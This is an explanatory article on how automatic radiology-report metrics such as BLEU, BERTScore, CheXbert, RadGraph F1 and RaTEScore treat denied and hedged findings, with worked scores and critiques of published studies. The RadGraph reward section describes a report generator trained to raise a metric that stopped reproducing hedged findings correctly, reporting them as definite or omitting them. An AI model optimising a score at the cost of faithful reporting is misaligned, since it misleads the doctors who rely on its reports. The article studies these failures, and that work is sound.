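# Radiology report metrics that check negation and entailment: how they work and what they miss

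## Why report metrics miss denied and doubtful findings

In a radiology report, a radiologist tells the treating doctor what an X-ray or scan shows. AI models can now draft these reports from the image, and their developers need an inexpensive way to measure how good the drafts are. Usually, the model writes a candidate report for each image in a set that radiologists have already reported on. A program then compares each candidate with the radiologist's report, called the reference report, and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. The program doesn't use the image. Developers average the scores over many reports to rank models. Some also train models to raise the score, so flaws in the scoring can lead models to write flawed reports.

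Radiologists report what they looked for and did not find, as well as what they found. "No pneumothorax" means that the radiologist checked for air between the lung and the chest wall and saw none, so a doctor can consider a collapsed lung a less likely cause of a patient's breathlessness. A finding's polarity is whether the report says it is present or absent. A polarity flip changes a denied finding to an asserted one, or the reverse. Radiologists also hedge, using wording such as "may represent pneumonia" or "cannot be excluded", to warn the doctor that the image is inconclusive and another test may be needed.

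Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReEvalMed*, consulted clinicians and published guidelines to list what a report metric should capture, including negation and uncertainty. Their example of a serious negation error is a candidate report that reads "Pneumothorax is present" when the reference reads "No evidence of pneumothorax". Their example for uncertainty is a candidate that reads "Pneumonia exists" when the radiologist called the pneumonia indeterminate. They class some changes in wording as harmless, such as a change from "No pleural effusion is seen" to "There is no definite pleural effusion", or from a possible infiltrate (a hazy patch in the lung) to a likely one.

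The oldest and most common metrics either count shared words or compare disease labels. Because of how they calculate scores, both approaches fail to distinguish properly between present, denied and doubtful findings. Several replacements don't use a large language model as judge. Some match findings together with their status, and others use models that test whether one sentence follows from another. Another, RadCliQ, combines existing metrics in a formula fitted to radiologists' error counts.

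### Counting shared words

An overlap metric scores a candidate by the words and word sequences it shares with the reference. BLEU, which began in machine translation, is the best known. In the version that counts single words and pairs of neighbouring words, BLEU-2, the score is

$$\text{BLEU-2} = B\sqrt{p_1\,p_2}, \qquad B = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1-r/c}\right)$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of the candidate's words that also occur in the reference, and $p_2$ is the same share for word pairs. $B$ lowers the score of a candidate that is shorter than the reference. The word counts of the reference and candidate are $r$ and $c$.

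Suppose the reference reads "No pleural effusion", meaning that there is no fluid around the lungs. Five possible candidates then score as follows.

| Candidate | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $B$ | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pleural effusion | 3/3 | 2/2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Pleural effusion | 2/2 | 1/1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Large pleural effusion | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Possible pleural effusion | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.58 |
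| No fluid in the pleural space | 2/6 | 0/5 | 1 | 0.00 |

"Pleural effusion" asserts what the radiologist denied, but both of its words and its only word pair occur in the reference, so $p_1$ and $p_2$ are both 1. The score drops to 0.61 only because the candidate is one word shorter than the reference. The correct paraphrase shares two of its six words with the reference and none of its word pairs, so it scores zero, although software that smooths zero counts would return a small number. A doubtful effusion and a large one get the same score, because "possible" and "large" each count as one word that the reference lacks. On ROUGE-L, a related metric based on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, the reversal scores 0.80 and the paraphrase 0.44.

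In a full-length report, reversing one finding barely lowers the score. If a candidate copies a 30-word reference but omits one "no" from the middle, all 29 of its words and 27 of its 28 word pairs still match, giving a BLEU-2 score of about 0.95.

BERTScore measures how similar words are instead of counting exact matches. A language model turns each word, in its context, into a vector, and the metric pairs each word in one text with the word in the other whose vector is closest. Precision is the average closeness over the candidate's words, recall is the average over the reference's words, and the score is the harmonic mean of the two.

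BERTScore helps with synonyms. A 2026 review, *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, gives the example of "no pneumothorax seen" and "no evidence of collapsed lung", which could score high under BERTScore and low under BLEU. BERTScore helps much less with polarity, because a missing "no" is only one word among many and the other words still have close matches.

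In *RaTEScore*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024) had a language model, Mixtral 8x7B, rewrite 847 radiology reports twice, once with synonyms that kept the meaning and once to say the opposite. A metric succeeded on a report if it scored the synonymous version higher than the opposite one. BLEU succeeded on 11.9% of the reports and BERTScore on 14.0%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the rewrites may be faulty, but random faults would tend to pull the results towards 50% and are unlikely to explain rates this low. More likely, the metrics failed because a reversal can keep most of the original words while a synonymous rewrite replaces many of them.

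### What a reversal costs in spine reports

More recently, Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026) tested standard metrics outside chest imaging, on lumbar spine MRI reports, in *Beyond Fluency*. They altered reference reports by fixed rules and scored each altered text against the original, on a scale where an exact copy gets 100 and random words of the same length get 0. Some rules left the diagnosis unchanged but swapped in synonyms, added stock phrases typical of chatbots ("This concludes the MRI report"), or duplicated the whole report. Other rules made the report wrong by turning "negative for" into "positive for" and "no evidence of" into "evidence of", or by moving findings to a different level of the spine.

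Paraphrasing lowered BERTScore by 6.6% and BLEU by 14.2%. Structural changes (stock phrases and duplication) lowered BERTScore by 11.5% and BLEU by 12.6%. Reversed negations lowered the score by 6.6% and misplaced findings by 5.3%. Palau and colleagues do not name the metric for these last two figures, but it is probably BERTScore, which their plot of the same alterations shows. If so, reversing a finding lowered BERTScore as much as a harmless paraphrase did, and a little over half as much as the structural changes did. They conclude that the metrics penalize style more than diagnostic error. For negation under BERTScore, this is true of the structural changes but not of paraphrasing.

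The exact sizes of the falls are somewhat uncertain. The detailed rules for negation remove or replace phrases that are already negative, so a report without any such phrase may have gone through unchanged and made the average fall look smaller. Duplicating a report also changes far more text than deleting a "no" does. But that difference also explains much of the result, because both metrics respond to how much of the wording has changed, and a very small change can reverse a diagnosis.

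### Comparing disease labels

Label matching compares the status of a fixed list of conditions instead of the wording. Most such comparisons now use *CheXbert* (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020), a language model that assigns 14 labels to a chest X-ray report. Twelve are abnormalities such as pneumonia, pneumothorax, fracture and pleural effusion, one covers support devices such as catheters and pacemakers, and the last is "No Finding". The model marks each label as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned, except "No Finding", which is either present or blank.

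CheXbert's labels are fairly accurate. Smit and colleagues trained the model on the output of an older rule-based program and then on reports that radiologists had labelled by hand. They tested it on 687 reports from a hospital whose reports were not used in training. They scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over the present, absent and uncertain statuses and then over the 14 conditions. CheXbert reached 0.798, and a radiologist whose labels they compared with a colleague's reached 0.805. The model also labels some awkward phrasing correctly. For "heart size is slightly larger but still within normal range", it marked an enlarged heart as absent, while the rule-based program had marked it as present.

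So the labels do carry polarity and doubt, and the loss comes when researchers turn them into a score. A common shortcut counts only the conditions that are present. It reduces the four statuses to yes or no, and someone has to decide on which side the uncertain ones fall:

| Wording in the report | CheXbert status | If uncertain counts as present | If uncertain counts as absent |
|---|---|---|---|
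| "Pneumonia" | present | yes | yes |
| "Possible pneumonia" | uncertain | yes | no |
| "No pneumonia" | absent | no | no |
| (nothing about pneumonia) | not mentioned | no | no |

Reversing a finding from present to absent, or the other way round, still lowers the score under either rule if the condition is on the list and the labeller gets it right, which is a real improvement on word overlap. But both rules treat "No pneumonia" the same as not mentioning pneumonia. A candidate report can therefore omit every denial in the reference without lowering its score, and one that wrongly rules out pneumonia loses no more than one that fails to mention it, although the false denial is more misleading. A hedged finding is counted either as a firm diagnosis or as if it were not mentioned.

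Denied and uncertain findings make up a large part of what radiologists write. Smit and colleagues tabulate the labels that the rule-based program assigned to 190,460 chest X-ray reports. The program labeled pneumothorax as denied in 70% of the reports that mention it. It labeled pneumonia as uncertain in 71% of the reports that mention it and as present in only 21%, so the way a metric treats uncertain labels determines how it counts most mentions of pneumonia.

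Scoring all four statuses separately would keep most of this information, though "uncertain" doesn't always mean that the radiologist hedged. In one of Smit and colleagues' examples, a radiologist writes that the contours of the mediastinum, the middle of the chest, are unchanged. The radiologist expresses no doubt, but Smit and colleagues label enlargement as uncertain because the report doesn't state whether the mediastinum was enlarged before.

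*Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, another 2026 review, notes that researchers also differ in which labeller they use and whether they score all 14 labels or only five: atelectasis (collapse of part of the lung), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), consolidation, oedema and pleural effusion. The short list omits pneumothorax and pneumonia, so a polarity flip in either does not affect a score based on that list.

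Even the long list omits most of what a report can contain, such as the side of a fracture or the size of a mass. In Zhao and colleagues' test comparing synonyms with opposites, CheXbert label matching succeeded on 66.6% of reports, far above BLEU and BERTScore. Many of the failures presumably involve findings the labels do not cover, since the benchmark spans nine kinds of imaging and 22 body regions, while CheXbert handles only the chest.

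### ReXVal, the common yardstick

Researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with radiologists' opinions, and most have used the same data. Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023), in *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*, picked 50 reference reports at random from the test portion of MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays and reports from a Boston hospital. For each reference, they searched the training portion for the report that scored highest on each of four metrics: BLEU, BERTScore, the similarity of CheXbert's internal vectors, and RadGraph F1, which matches findings extracted from the two texts. This gave 200 pairs of reference and candidate reports. The candidates are therefore existing reports about other images, not reports that a model wrote from the reference's X-ray.

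Six board-certified radiologists, who did not know how each candidate had come about, counted its errors against the reference. They kept clinically significant and insignificant errors apart and sorted both into six categories:

- false prediction of a finding
- omission of a finding
- wrong location or position
- wrong severity
- mention of a comparison that the reference does not make
- omission of a comparison that describes a change from an earlier study

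Researchers then rank the 200 pairs by metric score and by average error count. They often measure how well the two rankings agree with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from -1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

None of the categories is specific to negation or uncertainty. Polarity flips are still counted as errors. If the candidate asserts an effusion that the reference denies, that is a false prediction, and the reverse is an omission. But flips are counted together with all other invented or omitted findings, so a metric's good correlation with the totals does not show that it responds to flips in particular. A dropped hedge has no obvious category. One radiologist might count it as a false prediction, another as wrong severity, and a third might not count it as an error.

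*Radiology Report Generation Models Evaluation Dataset For Chest X-rays (RadEvalX)* (Calamida, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) filled part of this gap. It kept the six categories and added one for uncertainty that only the candidate expresses and another for uncertainty that only the reference expresses, but it still has no separate category for negation. The dataset contains 100 pairs of candidate and reference reports. A model wrote the candidates from the images, and two radiologists discussed each report until they agreed on the counts.

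ReXVal has other weaknesses as a test of metrics. Because every candidate report is the best match to its reference under some metric, Yu and colleagues warn that the set leans towards fairly good reports and may not represent generated reports that differ greatly from the reference. Zhao and colleagues object that the error counts are not adjusted for report length, so one error in a one-sentence report counts as much as one error in a twenty-sentence report.

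The radiologists also disagreed with each other. Li and colleagues used the individual counts to compute the correlation between every pair of radiologists for each error category in each of the four groups of candidates. The table gives the lowest and highest average correlation among the four groups. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean none.

| Error category | Significant errors | Insignificant errors |
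|---|---|---|
| False prediction | 0.321 to 0.553 | 0.163 to 0.238 |
| Omission | 0.414 to 0.451 | 0.209 to 0.295 |
| Location | 0.227 to 0.424 | -0.026 to 0.321 |
| Severity | 0.242 to 0.398 | -0.031 to 0.313 |
| Comparison added | 0.118 to 0.434 | -0.057 to -0.002 |
| Comparison omitted | 0.124 to 0.412 | -0.032 to 0.270 |

Li and colleagues conclude that a high correlation with these counts is not enough to show that a metric is clinically sound. That seems right, but the table makes ReXVal look somewhat worse than it is. If two radiologists spot the same error and only one calls it significant, agreement drops in both columns. Metrics are also compared with the average of six radiologists' counts, which is more reliable than any one radiologist's. If the counts of $k$ raters correlate at $r$, the reliability of their average is usually estimated as $kr/(1+(k-1)r)$. For six raters, a correlation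 of 0.45 gives a reliability of 0.83, and a correlation of 0.12 gives only 0.45. Correlations for significant false predictions and omissions, the categories that include polarity flips, are mostly near 0.45 or a little above. ReXVal can therefore distinguish a metric that tracks missing and invented findings from one that does not. It is poorly suited to measuring small differences between metrics, and it gives almost no information about hedges.

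Tests on altered reports can fill in what the correlations leave out, and Li and colleagues later built 400 pairs of original and rewritten reports for the purpose. Such tests have to include harmless rewording, since a metric whose score collapsed at any edit would otherwise look excellent, and a reversal has to cost clearly more than a paraphrase. For any metric, then, there are three things to check:

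1. Does the score fall when the candidate reverses a finding, as from "No pleural effusion" to "Pleural effusion"?
2. Does it fall when the candidate drops or adds a hedge, as from "Possible pneumonia" to "Pneumonia"?
3. Does it stay up when only the wording changes, as from "No pleural effusion" to "No fluid in the pleural space"?

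## RadGraph F1: matching findings with their status

RadGraph F1 scores a candidate report by the clinical terms it shares with the reference. A term counts as shared only if it has the same status in both reports. Jain, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) defined the statuses in *RadGraph* and trained a model to extract the terms. Yu and colleagues, who collected ReXVal, then built the metric on that model's output.

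### Turning a report into a graph

The extractor turns each report into a graph with entities as nodes and the relations between them as arrows. An entity is a word or a run of adjacent words that names either anatomy, such as "lung", or an observation, such as "effusion" or "increased". Every observation is labeled definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent, while anatomy has a single label. Entities are usually short. For example, "left lower lung" can become three anatomy entities, according to *RadGraph2* (Khanna, Dejl and colleagues, 2023), an extension of the scheme.

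Relations have three types:

- *Located at* runs from an observation to the anatomy it concerns.
- *Modify* runs from a describing word to the term it describes, as from "left" to "lung".
- *Suggestive of* runs from one observation to another that the radiologist infers from it, as from overinflated lungs to chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

The word "no" is not an entity. In both "no pneumothorax" and "no evidence of pneumothorax", the extractor should label "pneumothorax" as definitely absent and ignore the other words.

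Jain and colleagues trained the extractor on 500 MIMIC-CXR reports that board-certified radiologists had annotated with 14,579 entities and 10,889 relations. On average, 88% of the sentences describing findings or conclusions contained something to annotate, so the scheme captures much that CheXbert's 14 labels leave out.

### What a reversal, a hedge and a synonym cost

Two entities match if their words and their labels are both the same. Two relations match if they have the same type and the entities at both ends match. If $m$ items match, out of $n_c$ in the candidate and $n_r$ in the reference, then

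$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{n_c + n_r}, \qquad \text{RadGraph F1} = \frac{F_1^{\text{entities}} + F_1^{\text{relations}}}{2}$$

A model's overall score is the average over all pairs of reports, according to the review *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering*.

Going by the published annotation examples, the entities in the reference "There is no left pleural effusion" are "left" and "pleural", both labeled as anatomy, and "effusion", labeled as definitely absent. "Left" modifies "pleural", and a *located at* relation runs from "effusion" to "pleural". If extraction is correct, six candidates score as follows.

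| Candidate | Entity F1 | Relation F1 | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No left pleural effusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| There is a left pleural effusion | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Possible left pleural effusion | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| There is no right pleural effusion | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| There is no left pleural fluid | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| No fluid in the left pleural space | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

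In the reversed report, "left", "pleural" and the relation between them still match. "Effusion" does not match because its label has changed from absent to present, so its link to "pleural" does not match either. The hedged report loses the same two matches. RadGraph has a separate label for uncertainty, but exact matching gives no partial credit, so "possible effusion" is penalized as much as "effusion" when the reference denies one. Likewise, if the reference reads "possible effusion", asserting the effusion and denying it are penalized equally.

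RadGraph F1 also penalizes synonyms. Replacing "effusion" with "fluid" lowers the score as much as reversing the finding, and the longer but correct paraphrase in the last row scores half as much as the reversal. Rewording avoids a penalty only when the extractor ignores the changed words, such as "there is".

The reversal still scores 0.58 because two of its three entities are anatomy. A reversed finding without anatomy words scores zero. For example, RadGraph labels both "focal" and "consolidation" absent in "No focal consolidation", so neither matches its counterpart in "Focal consolidation".

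As with BLEU, reversing one finding in a full-length report lowers the score only a little. The reports that Jain and colleagues used for training and development average about 29 entities and 22 relations. A copy of such a report with one finding reversed scores about 0.96 if the reversal breaks one entity and one relation. The 30-word copy with one "no" missing scored 0.95 on BLEU-2. RadGraph F1 improves on BLEU mainly because changes to filler words don't lower the score, and much less because reversals lower it more.

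RadGraph F1 does not penalize some reversals. Suppose the reference reads "Left pleural effusion. No right pleural effusion" and the candidate reads "Right pleural effusion. No left pleural effusion". The candidate is wrong about both sides, but it scores 1 because the two reports contain the same six entities with the same labels and the same four relations. The side attaches to "pleural" and the status attaches to "effusion", and no single relation connects the side to the status.

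Published scores also depend on which version of RadGraph F1 was used. *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which presents an open-source collection of report metrics, notes that versions differ in how they judge whether entities and relations are correct. A version that ignored the labels when comparing relations would give the reversed effusion 0.83 instead of 0.58.

### How accurately the extractor assigns status

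Jain and colleagues tested the extractor on 50 reports from MIMIC-CXR and 50 from CheXpert, a collection from Stanford Hospital. Two radiologists independently annotated every report. An entity counted as correct only if the extractor got its exact words and label right. The table compares the extractor's F1 with the F1 between the two radiologists.

| Label | Extractor, MIMIC-CXR | Radiologists, MIMIC-CXR | Extractor, CheXpert | Radiologists, CheXpert |
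|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 0.968 | 0.994 | 0.941 | 0.944 |
| Definitely present | 0.922 | 0.981 | 0.884 | 0.917 |
| Definitely absent | 0.952 | 0.996 | 0.910 | 0.960 |
| Uncertain | 0.700 | 0.953 | 0.714 | 0.757 |

The extractor handles denied findings well, so it should usually detect a plain reversal. It is much less reliable on uncertain findings. On the MIMIC-CXR reports, the errors clearly come from the extractor, since the radiologists nearly always agreed with each other. On the Stanford reports, the radiologists often disagreed too, which suggests that the line between "uncertain" and "present" is unclear. Both results rest on few cases, about 43 uncertain entities in one set and 56 in the other.

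These errors affect the score when the two reports use different wording. In one of Jain and colleagues' examples, a radiologist annotated "with suggestion of osteopenia" (low bone density) as definitely present, but the extractor labelled it uncertain. A candidate that reported osteopenia without the hedge would lose credit for a difference that the radiologist did not see. If the extractor wrongly labelled a hedged finding as present, a candidate that left out the hedge could still get full credit.

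Relations make up half the score and are harder to extract than entities. The extractor's F1 for relations was 0.823 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.725 on CheXpert, compared with 0.947 and 0.745 between radiologists. A report that repeats the reference word for word still scores 1, because the extractor makes the same mistakes in both texts. But faithful reports usually differ in wording, so extraction errors and synonyms both lower their scores. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, a 2026 assessment of one report generator, cites the extractor's accuracy to argue that even a perfectly faithful report would score well below 1, though this does not apply to exact copies. It puts typical published scores for chest X-ray models at about 0.15 to 0.49.

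### RadGraph as a training reward

In *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022) used RadGraph as a reward, the score that a model learns to raise in reinforcement learning. They tried three variants, each of which turns the two reports into sets of items and calculates the F1 between the sets.

| Variant | What each item contains | Item for "effusion" in "no left pleural effusion" |
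|---|---|---|
| $\text{RG}_E$ | the entity and its label | (effusion, absent) |
| $\text{RG}_{ER}$ | the same, plus whether any relation starts from the entity | (effusion, absent, 1) |
| $\text{RG}_{\overline{ER}}$ | the entity and its label, plus the type and target of a relation that starts from it | (effusion, absent, pleural, located at) |

All three variants use the status label. If the candidate reverses the effusion's status or hedges it, the effusion item doesn't match under any variant, but the items for "left" and "pleural" still do, so the reward is 0.67 in every case. Delbrouck and colleagues argue that the label lets the reward penalize contradictions without a separate NLI model.

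Their report generator was small, with 25.8 million parameters. It combined an image network with a one-layer language model that wrote the findings section. The model first learned to reproduce radiologists' text from 152,173 MIMIC-CXR examples. In the reinforcement learning stage, it sampled a report $Y$ for an image, and training followed the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \approx -\left(r(Y) - r(\bar{Y})\right)\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(Y)$$

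Here $r(Y)$ is the sampled report's reward, $r(\bar{Y})$ is a baseline that estimates the model's current reward, and $p_\theta(Y)$ is the model's probability of generating the report. Training makes reports that score above the baseline more likely and the others less likely.

Rewarding entities alone would encourage ungrammatical strings of clinical keywords. Delbrouck and colleagues therefore gave the RadGraph reward and BERTScore a weight of 0.495 each, and the original text-prediction objective the remaining 0.01.

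They report relative gains of up to 14.2% on MIMIC-CXR and 25.3% on Open-i, an Indiana University collection that they used only for testing. The baseline is a model that Miura and colleagues trained in 2021 with a different reward, fact_ENTNLI. That reward accepts an entity if the reference also contains it and an NLI model finds no contradiction between the sentences around it. On MIMIC-CXR, the $\text{RG}_{ER}$ model scored 43.3 out of 100 on fact_ENTNLI and the older model scored 37.9, even though the older model was trained to raise that score. The Open-i figures are inconsistent because the results table gives 58.9 against 47.1, a gain of about 25%, while the text gives 55.0, a gain of about 17%.

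The reward probably does not account for the whole lead on MIMIC-CXR. Before reinforcement learning, Delbrouck and colleagues' model already scored 26.8 on fact_ENTNLI, and Miura and colleagues' model scored 24.4. On Open-i the two models started almost level, at 42.6 and 42.9, so the gain there is better evidence that the reward helped, whichever figure is right.

The $\text{RG}_{ER}$ model also did better on other measures. Its F1 on five CheXbert labels was 62.2, against 56.7 for the older model. Two radiologists compared reports from the two models on up to 100 studies and on average preferred those from the $\text{RG}_{ER}$ model. The strictest variant, $\text{RG}_{\overline{ER}}$, did worse than $\text{RG}_{ER}$ on most metrics. Delbrouck and colleagues suspect that it gave too little credit for partly correct relations.

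The results by status are less encouraging. The next table compares the model before reinforcement learning with the $\text{RG}_{ER}$ model on the MIMIC-CXR test set. Precision is the percentage of the model's entities of a given status that match the reference, and recall is the percentage of the reference's entities of that status that the model reproduces.

| Status | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
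|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely present | 26.6 | 33.6 | 15.7 | 29.8 |
| Definitely absent | 29.8 | 49.5 | 48.4 | 47.3 |
| Uncertain | 13.5 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

After training, the model's reports matched the radiologist's far more often on which findings were absent, but the model no longer reproduced any hedged finding correctly. It reported 30% of them as definitely present or absent and omitted the rest.

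Under exact matching, a hedged finding gets credit only when the radiologist hedged too, and only about 8% of the observations that the extractor found in MIMIC-CXR are uncertain. When it is unclear whether there is an effusion, a model will therefore usually score higher by guessing the most likely status than by hedging. However, the model rarely hedged correctly even before this training, and BERTScore supplied half the reward, so RadGraph may not be the only cause.

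*Improving Radiology Report Generation Quality and Diversity through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also notes that models trained with such rewards write repetitive reports.

### Later versions of the scheme

In RadGraph2, Khanna and colleagues kept the three statuses and added labels for change since an earlier scan, such as a condition that has worsened or resolved. In "opacity has completely cleared", for example, "cleared" can take a label for resolution, which distinguishes a finding that has gone away from one that the radiologist only reports as absent.

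RadGraph's status labels can miss what a sentence means for the patient. In "lungs are clear", the observation "clear" is labeled definitely present, even though the sentence means that nothing is wrong. *CXRGraph* (Liao, Heung and colleagues, 2025), a more recent extension, keeps the three statuses but can also mark an observation as normal or abnormal, so "clear" becomes present and normal. In principle, a metric could use the extra mark to treat "the heart is normal" and "the heart is not enlarged" as both reassuring. However, Liao and colleagues built the scheme to clean up training data for report generators and did not propose a new score.

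They found many inconsistencies in the original RadGraph annotations, so they also had two annotators revise them together. Their extractor reached an F1 of 96.6% over all entity types but only 78.3% on uncertain observations. They suggest inconsistent annotation and too few training examples may both contribute. The original 500 RadGraph reports contain only 680 uncertain entities. In *RadGraph-XL*, Delbrouck (2025) released a larger set of expert annotations, which could help with the shortage. Better extraction would not change the matching rule, which counts a hedge and a denial as equally wrong when the reference asserts a finding.

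## RaTEScore: matching entities by meaning and polarity

RadGraph F1 uses exact matching, so it treats "fluid" and "effusion" as different findings, and a correct paraphrase can lower the score more than a reversed finding. Zhao and colleagues designed RaTEScore to allow for synonyms while remaining sensitive to negation. Like RadGraph F1, it extracts entities from both reports. It then compares how close the entities' names are in meaning and records polarity separately, in a type label. Zhao and colleagues also wanted a metric for more than chest X-rays, and their data include CT, MRI, ultrasound and mammography.

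### From two reports to one score

The first step is a recogniser, a language model that finds the entities in each report and gives each one of five types.

| Type | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | parts of the body | "lung" |
| Abnormality | features on the image, such as masses and effusions | "pleural effusion" in "Pleural effusion" |
| Non-Abnormality | the same features when the report denies them | "pleural effusion" in "No evidence of pleural effusion" |
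| Disease | diagnoses that the radiologist draws from the features | "pneumonia" in "Pneumonia" |
| Non-Disease | diagnoses that the report denies | "pneumonia" in "No pneumonia" |

A second model, BioLORD, turns each entity's name into a vector. Its developers trained it on medical terms and their definitions, so synonyms such as "lung" and "pulmonary" should get similar vectors. BioLORD receives only the name, so "pleural effusion" gets the same vector whether the report asserts or denies it, and only the entity's type can distinguish the two cases.

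Let $x$ be the reference, with entity vectors $f_i$ and types $t_i$, and let $\hat{x}$ be the candidate, with vectors $\hat{f}_j$ and types $\hat{t}_j$. For each candidate entity $j$, the metric finds the reference entity $i^*$ whose name is closest, measured by the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \cos(f_i, \hat{f}_j)$$

The pair earns credit equal to that cosine, reduced by a penalty factor $p$ if the types differ:

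$$s_j = \begin{cases} \cos(f_{i^*}, \hat{f}_j) & \text{if } t_{i^*} = \hat{t}_j \\ p\,\cos(f_{i^*}, \hat{f}_j) & \text{if } t_{i^*} \neq \hat{t}_j \end{cases}$$

The score in this direction is a weighted average of the credits:

$$S(x, \hat{x}) = \frac{\sum_j W(t_{i^*}, \hat{t}_j)\, s_j}{\sum_j W(t_{i^*}, \hat{t}_j)}$$

$W$ is a 5 × 5 table with one weight for every combination of types. Zhao and colleagues included it because some matches matter more than others. They argue that readers assume a body part is normal unless the report states otherwise, so agreement on an abnormality should count for more than agreement on a normal finding.

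$S(x, \hat{x})$ resembles precision, because it checks each of the candidate's entities against the reference. The metric repeats the calculation with the reports swapped to get $S(\hat{x}, x)$, which resembles recall. RaTEScore is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$\text{RaTEScore} = \frac{2\,S(x, \hat{x})\,S(\hat{x}, x)}{S(x, \hat{x}) + S(\hat{x}, x)}$$

As written, the formula applies $p$ whenever the types differ, even if they are Abnormality and Disease and both reports therefore assert the finding. The released software applies $p$ only when one type is negative and the other is Abnormality or Disease, which better suits the purpose of $p$.

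RaTEScore sets no minimum similarity for a pair. If the candidate omits a finding, the metric pairs the reference's entity with the closest of the candidate's other entities, so the omitted finding still adds something to the score. Omitting a denial will usually lower the score less than reversing it, provided the closest remaining entity has the same type and a cosine above $p$. This order is sensible because a false finding misleads the doctor more than an omission does.

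### The catheter example

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the calculation with an example about a Foley catheter, a tube that drains the bladder. The reference reads "A Foley catheter is in situ" and the candidate reads "A Foley catheter is not in place". Each yields two entities.

| Candidate entity | Closest reference entity | Cosine | Candidate type | Reference type | Credit | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
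| Foley catheter | Foley catheter | 1.00 | Anatomy | Anatomy | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| not in place | in situ | 0.83 | Abnormality | Non-Abnormality | 0.83 × 0.36 = 0.30 | 0.94 |

In this direction the weighted average of the two credits is

$$\frac{0.94\,(0.30) + 0.91\,(1.00)}{1.85} = 0.644$$

The pairs are the same in the other direction, but the second has a weight of 0.83 because $W$ depends on which report has which type. That gives $S(\hat{x}, x) = 0.666$, and the harmonic mean of the two scores is 0.655. Zhao and colleagues print 0.676, which cannot be right because a harmonic mean always lies between the two scores. They also give $p$ as 0.37 in the text but use 0.36 in the calculation, which changes the result by less than 0.01.

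So a candidate that states the opposite of the reference still gets about two thirds of the full score. The vectors for "not in place" and "in situ" are similar despite the opposite meanings, with a cosine of 0.83. If the recogniser had given both phrases the same type, the score would have been about 0.92 with the same weights, so nearly all of the drop due to polarity comes from $p$.

A reversal costs most when nothing else is in the sentence. If the reference reads "No pleural effusion", the candidate reads "Pleural effusion", and the recogniser extracts only "pleural effusion" from each, the score is exactly $p$, or 0.36. With $n$ equally weighted entities, of which $k$ change polarity and the rest stay the same, the score is

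$$1 - (1 - p)\frac{k}{n} = 1 - 0.64\,\frac{k}{n}$$

Reversing the polarity of one entity out of two gives a score of 0.68, and reversing one out of four gives 0.84. A harmless paraphrase that rewords every entity ranks above the reversal only if the new names have an average cosine similarity with the old ones above 0.68 or 0.84, respectively. Because the score averages over entities, a single reversal lowers it even less in a full-length report.

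### Fitting the penalty and the weights

Zhao and colleagues used an automated search to find values of $p$ and the 25 weights that produced scores that agreed with radiologists' ratings of pairs of texts. The search method, the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, tries many settings and concentrates on values similar to those that have worked well. They used 80% of the rated pairs for the search and kept the other 20% for testing.

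The radiologists' ratings cover all kinds of error together, so the fitted $p$ is the value that best reproduced their overall judgments. It may not reflect how serious they would consider a reversal on its own. If few of the rated pairs contained a plain reversal, the ratings would have constrained $p$ only loosely.

The weights also come in more than one version. For ReXVal, where most reports are fairly long, Zhao and colleagues used weights fitted to full reports instead of single sentences. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) also reports using the "long" matrix. Scores from papers that do not name the version may not be comparable.

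### Where the recogniser can lose polarity

In the catheter example, "in situ" is a Non-Abnormality although the sentence denies nothing, and "not in place" is an Abnormality although it contains "not". The negative types cover both what is denied and what is normal. This can help when a reference calls the heart normal in size and the candidate calls it enlarged. Neither description uses a negation word, but their types differ, so the metric can apply the penalty if it pairs them. RadGraph labels both descriptions as present, a gap that Liao and colleagues tried to fill by adding a mark for normal and abnormal observations.

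The scheme is less helpful for the catheter itself. It has no type for devices, so the recogniser labels the catheter Anatomy, which has no negative counterpart. If it gave the same label to the catheter in "No Foley catheter", that report would score 1 against "Foley catheter". Chest reports often state whether tubes and lines are present, so such errors could matter.

The recogniser learned the types from a dataset called RaTE-NER. Its first part consists of 13,235 sentences that annotators labelled by hand, taken from 1,816 hospital reports in MIMIC-IV. To cover rarer conditions, Zhao and colleagues added 33,605 sentences from Radiopaedia, an online library of radiology cases, and labelled these automatically:

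1. GPT-4 extracted the entities, guided by a few hand-labelled examples.
2. A program removed entities that did not closely resemble any term in standard medical vocabularies, and then sentences in which too little of the text was labelled.
3. medspaCy, a toolkit for processing clinical text, and a search for words such as "no", "without", "unremarkable" and "intact" determined polarity.

About 45% of the negative entities in the training data come from the automatically labelled part. Rules like those in the third step can mark a finding as absent when it is present, as with the effusion in "no change in the effusion". A model trained on such mistakes may repeat them, though the hand-labelled sentences should correct some of them. Negative entities make up 13% of the training findings and diagnoses from Radiopaedia, compared with 51% of those from the hospital reports.

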